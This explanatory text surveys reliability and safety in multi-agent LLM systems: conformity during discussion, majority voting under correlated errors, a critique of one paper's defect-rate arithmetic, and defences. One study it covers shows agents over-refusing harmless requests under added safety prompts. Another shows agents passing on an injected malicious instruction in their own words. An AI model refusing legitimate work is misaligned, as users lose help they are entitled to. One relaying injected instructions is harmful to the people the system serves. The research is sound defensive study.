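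Conformity can lead a group to the wrong answer even when most of its agents start with the right one. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents discussing a question about spiders. Four began with the right answer and three with the wrong one, all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds of reading one another's explanations, the group settled on the wrong answer. One agent switched from the right answer, held with 0.63 confidence, to the wrong one, held with 0.80. A majority vote before the discussion would have given the right answer.

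This example was chosen to illustrate the problem, but *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a larger set of tests. Other agents' answers were more effective at misleading models that had been right than at correcting models that had been wrong. Models were also more likely to choose an answer labelled as coming from an authority, whether or not it was correct.

A program can keep agents from conforming to each other by collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees the others. Reid and colleagues note that agents can conform even in a vote if they can watch the votes come in. However, hiding the votes does not help agents catch errors they all tend to miss.

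### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose three agents independently look up the price of a heat pump, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority can be wrong only if exactly two agents are wrong or all three are. If the wrong agents always give the same wrong price, the probability of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If the three agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, even though the company pays for three.

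Most groups fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the agents are all right or all wrong together on a share *r* of questions and independent on the rest. The error rate of the vote is then *r* × 10% plus (1 − *r*) times the rate for a vote of independent agents.

| Voters | Independent | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 10% |
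| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding voters reduces only the independent part of the error. With *r* = 0.1, the error rate can't fall below 1% however many agents vote.

Voting can also increase errors on hard questions. If each of three independent agents is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can weaken a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weak and strong models equal votes probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

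Agents can share errors through their sources as well as their models. Three agents that run the same search may all read the same blog post, even if three different companies built their models. For the heat-pump price, having one agent check the manufacturer's price list would probably help more than adding two more web searches.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes very strong claims for voting. Its system, developed at the AI company Lyzr, divides a job into small tasks and gives each one to five agents that use different cheap models. A program groups answers with similar meanings and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports that this cut errors 14,700-fold, from 5% to 3.4 per million, which is the defect rate allowed by the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.

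This figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the one used above for independent voters. Even with no errors, a test would need about 880,000 tasks to establish with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 3.4 per million.

The calculation doesn't give 3.4 either. For 13 independent agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1 error per million. The system doesn't normally use 13 agents, because it starts with five and adds more only after a close vote. By the same formula, at least four of the first five are wrong about 30 times per million. If those wrong agents give the same answer, the system accepts it without asking any others.

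Correlated errors matter far more. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08, and their formula for correlated errors is the same as the one behind the table above. With *r* = 0.08, it gives

0.08 × 5% = 0.4%,

or 4,000 errors per million, before adding the tiny independent part. That is more than a thousand times the advertised rate. The paper states that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard. Solving the same formula for 13 agents gives a limit below 0.0001.

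Cutting errors from 50,000 per million to 4,000 would still help with a task such as copying figures from invoices. But the difference between 3.4 and 4,000 errors per million is crucial for a company deciding whether a person still needs to check the invoices. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that every agent shares.

### What checkers and lead agents catch

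A vote needs several answers to the same question, but a checker can examine a single report. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured how often different kinds of error appeared, with and without some form of checking:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent agents | Peers that debate | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Wrong number | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
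| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | Not applicable | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Lead agents were best at catching missing context, perhaps because they see all the subagents' reports. They were worse at catching wrong numbers, which are hard to check without redoing the calculation. Adding direct messages between subagents raised the share of wrong numbers to 26.4% and the share of coordination failures to 12.4%, so extra communication can undo some of the benefit of a lead agent.

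The designs with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. Yet teams with a lead agent failed about as many tasks as a single agent. One likely reason is that all the designs had the same total token budget, so coordination left fewer tokens for the tasks themselves. Some of the corrected errors may also not have affected the result.

In tests that mixed strong and weak models, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong lead agent. A company that can afford only a few calls to an expensive model may therefore get better results by using them for research rather than supervision.

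Checkers can share blind spots, just as voters can. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. But two copies with the same model, prompt and evidence might miss exactly the same errors. The reviewers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues were in a similar position, because they mostly read the same messages that had misled the rest of the team.

### Tracking where claims came from

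Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks individual claims as they pass between agents, without changing the agents or the connections between them.

1. The program splits each message into separate claims and records who made them.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It releases claims that follow from them and blocks claims that contradict them.
3. It treats every other claim as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it passes these on with a warning, checks only those from influential agents or checks them all.
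4. It returns a message that contains a blocked claim to its sender, with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claim.

The limit on attempts prevents the endless exchange between a worker and a checker described earlier. The table compares the three settings with a simpler method in which each agent reviews its own message. The last two columns cover only successful runs.

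| Method | Usable result without the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Pass on uncertain claims with a warning | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Check uncertain claims from influential agents | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

Self-review used the fewest tokens per run, but more than two-thirds of its runs failed. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, self-review used about 40,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 24,000 for the new defence at its lowest-token setting. Moving from that setting to checking everything raises the success rate by five percentage points and nearly triples token use.

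When Xie and colleagues let the program check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. Checking alone still used nearly five times as many tokens as no defence.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the program could check claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. A company researching heat-pump prices usually wouldn't have a reliable list to check them against. If it did, it wouldn't need the research. The defence was also less dependable in LangGraph, where the cheapest setting kept the error out of only 58.3% of final products in one type of attack.

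### Defences that make agents less cooperative

A defence can keep errors out but block useful work too. For comparison, Xie and colleagues tested one method that replaced a whole message if it seemed unsafe. It kept the error out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of runs gave a result that was both usable and free of the error.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar trade-off with malicious instructions instead of false claims. The researchers simulated a laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction, which the agents often passed on in their own words. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence and counted how often the attack failed. They separately measured how often agents agreed to unusual but harmless requests.

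They tried two defences. The first added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The second, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request. Both defences had a passive version, in which agents only refuse, and an active version, in which they also warn the others.

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Harmless requests accepted |
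|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the agents reject nearly everything unusual, including harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defence and only 16.7% with active instructions. The vaccines did not reduce acceptance on average, so the trade-off depends on the defence and may be avoidable. Perhaps an example of a good refusal shows a model more clearly what to refuse than a general warning does.

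The effects differed between models. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo more vulnerable, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks were simple. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. The lesson is to test a defence on ordinary work as well as on attacks. The same applies to defences against false claims, which can lower accuracy if they also block correct messages.

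### Paying for an extra check

Voters can work in parallel, so a vote adds more to the bill than to the waiting time. But the program may have to wait for the slowest voter. If each voter has a 10% chance of taking more than a minute, at least one will take that long 27% of the time with three voters and 75% of the time with 13. Patel and colleagues put the extra delay for five voters at about 47%.

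The paper also reports a cost saving of 80% compared with an expensive model. Its system takes about six votes per task on average, so each vote would have to cost about a thirtieth as much as one call to the expensive model. But elsewhere the paper describes the cheap models as five times cheaper, and at that price six votes would cost more than the single call.

A program can often get the benefit of a three-agent vote with only slightly more than two calls per question, by asking two agents first and calling the third only if they disagree. If the agents are independent, each is wrong 10% of the time, and wrong agents give the same answer, the first two disagree on 18% of questions, so the average is 2.18 calls instead of three. The error rate is 2.8%, the same as when all three agents always vote. But the questions that need a third call take about twice as long.

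A checker has to wait for a draft, so its whole running time adds to the delay. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. Suppose 10% of the price researcher's reports are wrong, each wrong report costs the company $50 to fix later, and a checker catches 60% of them. The check then saves an average of $3 per report, so it is well worth 30 cents. A second checker that reads the same material and misses the same errors would save nothing more. One that looked at the manufacturer's price list and caught 60% of the remaining errors would save another $1.20 per report.
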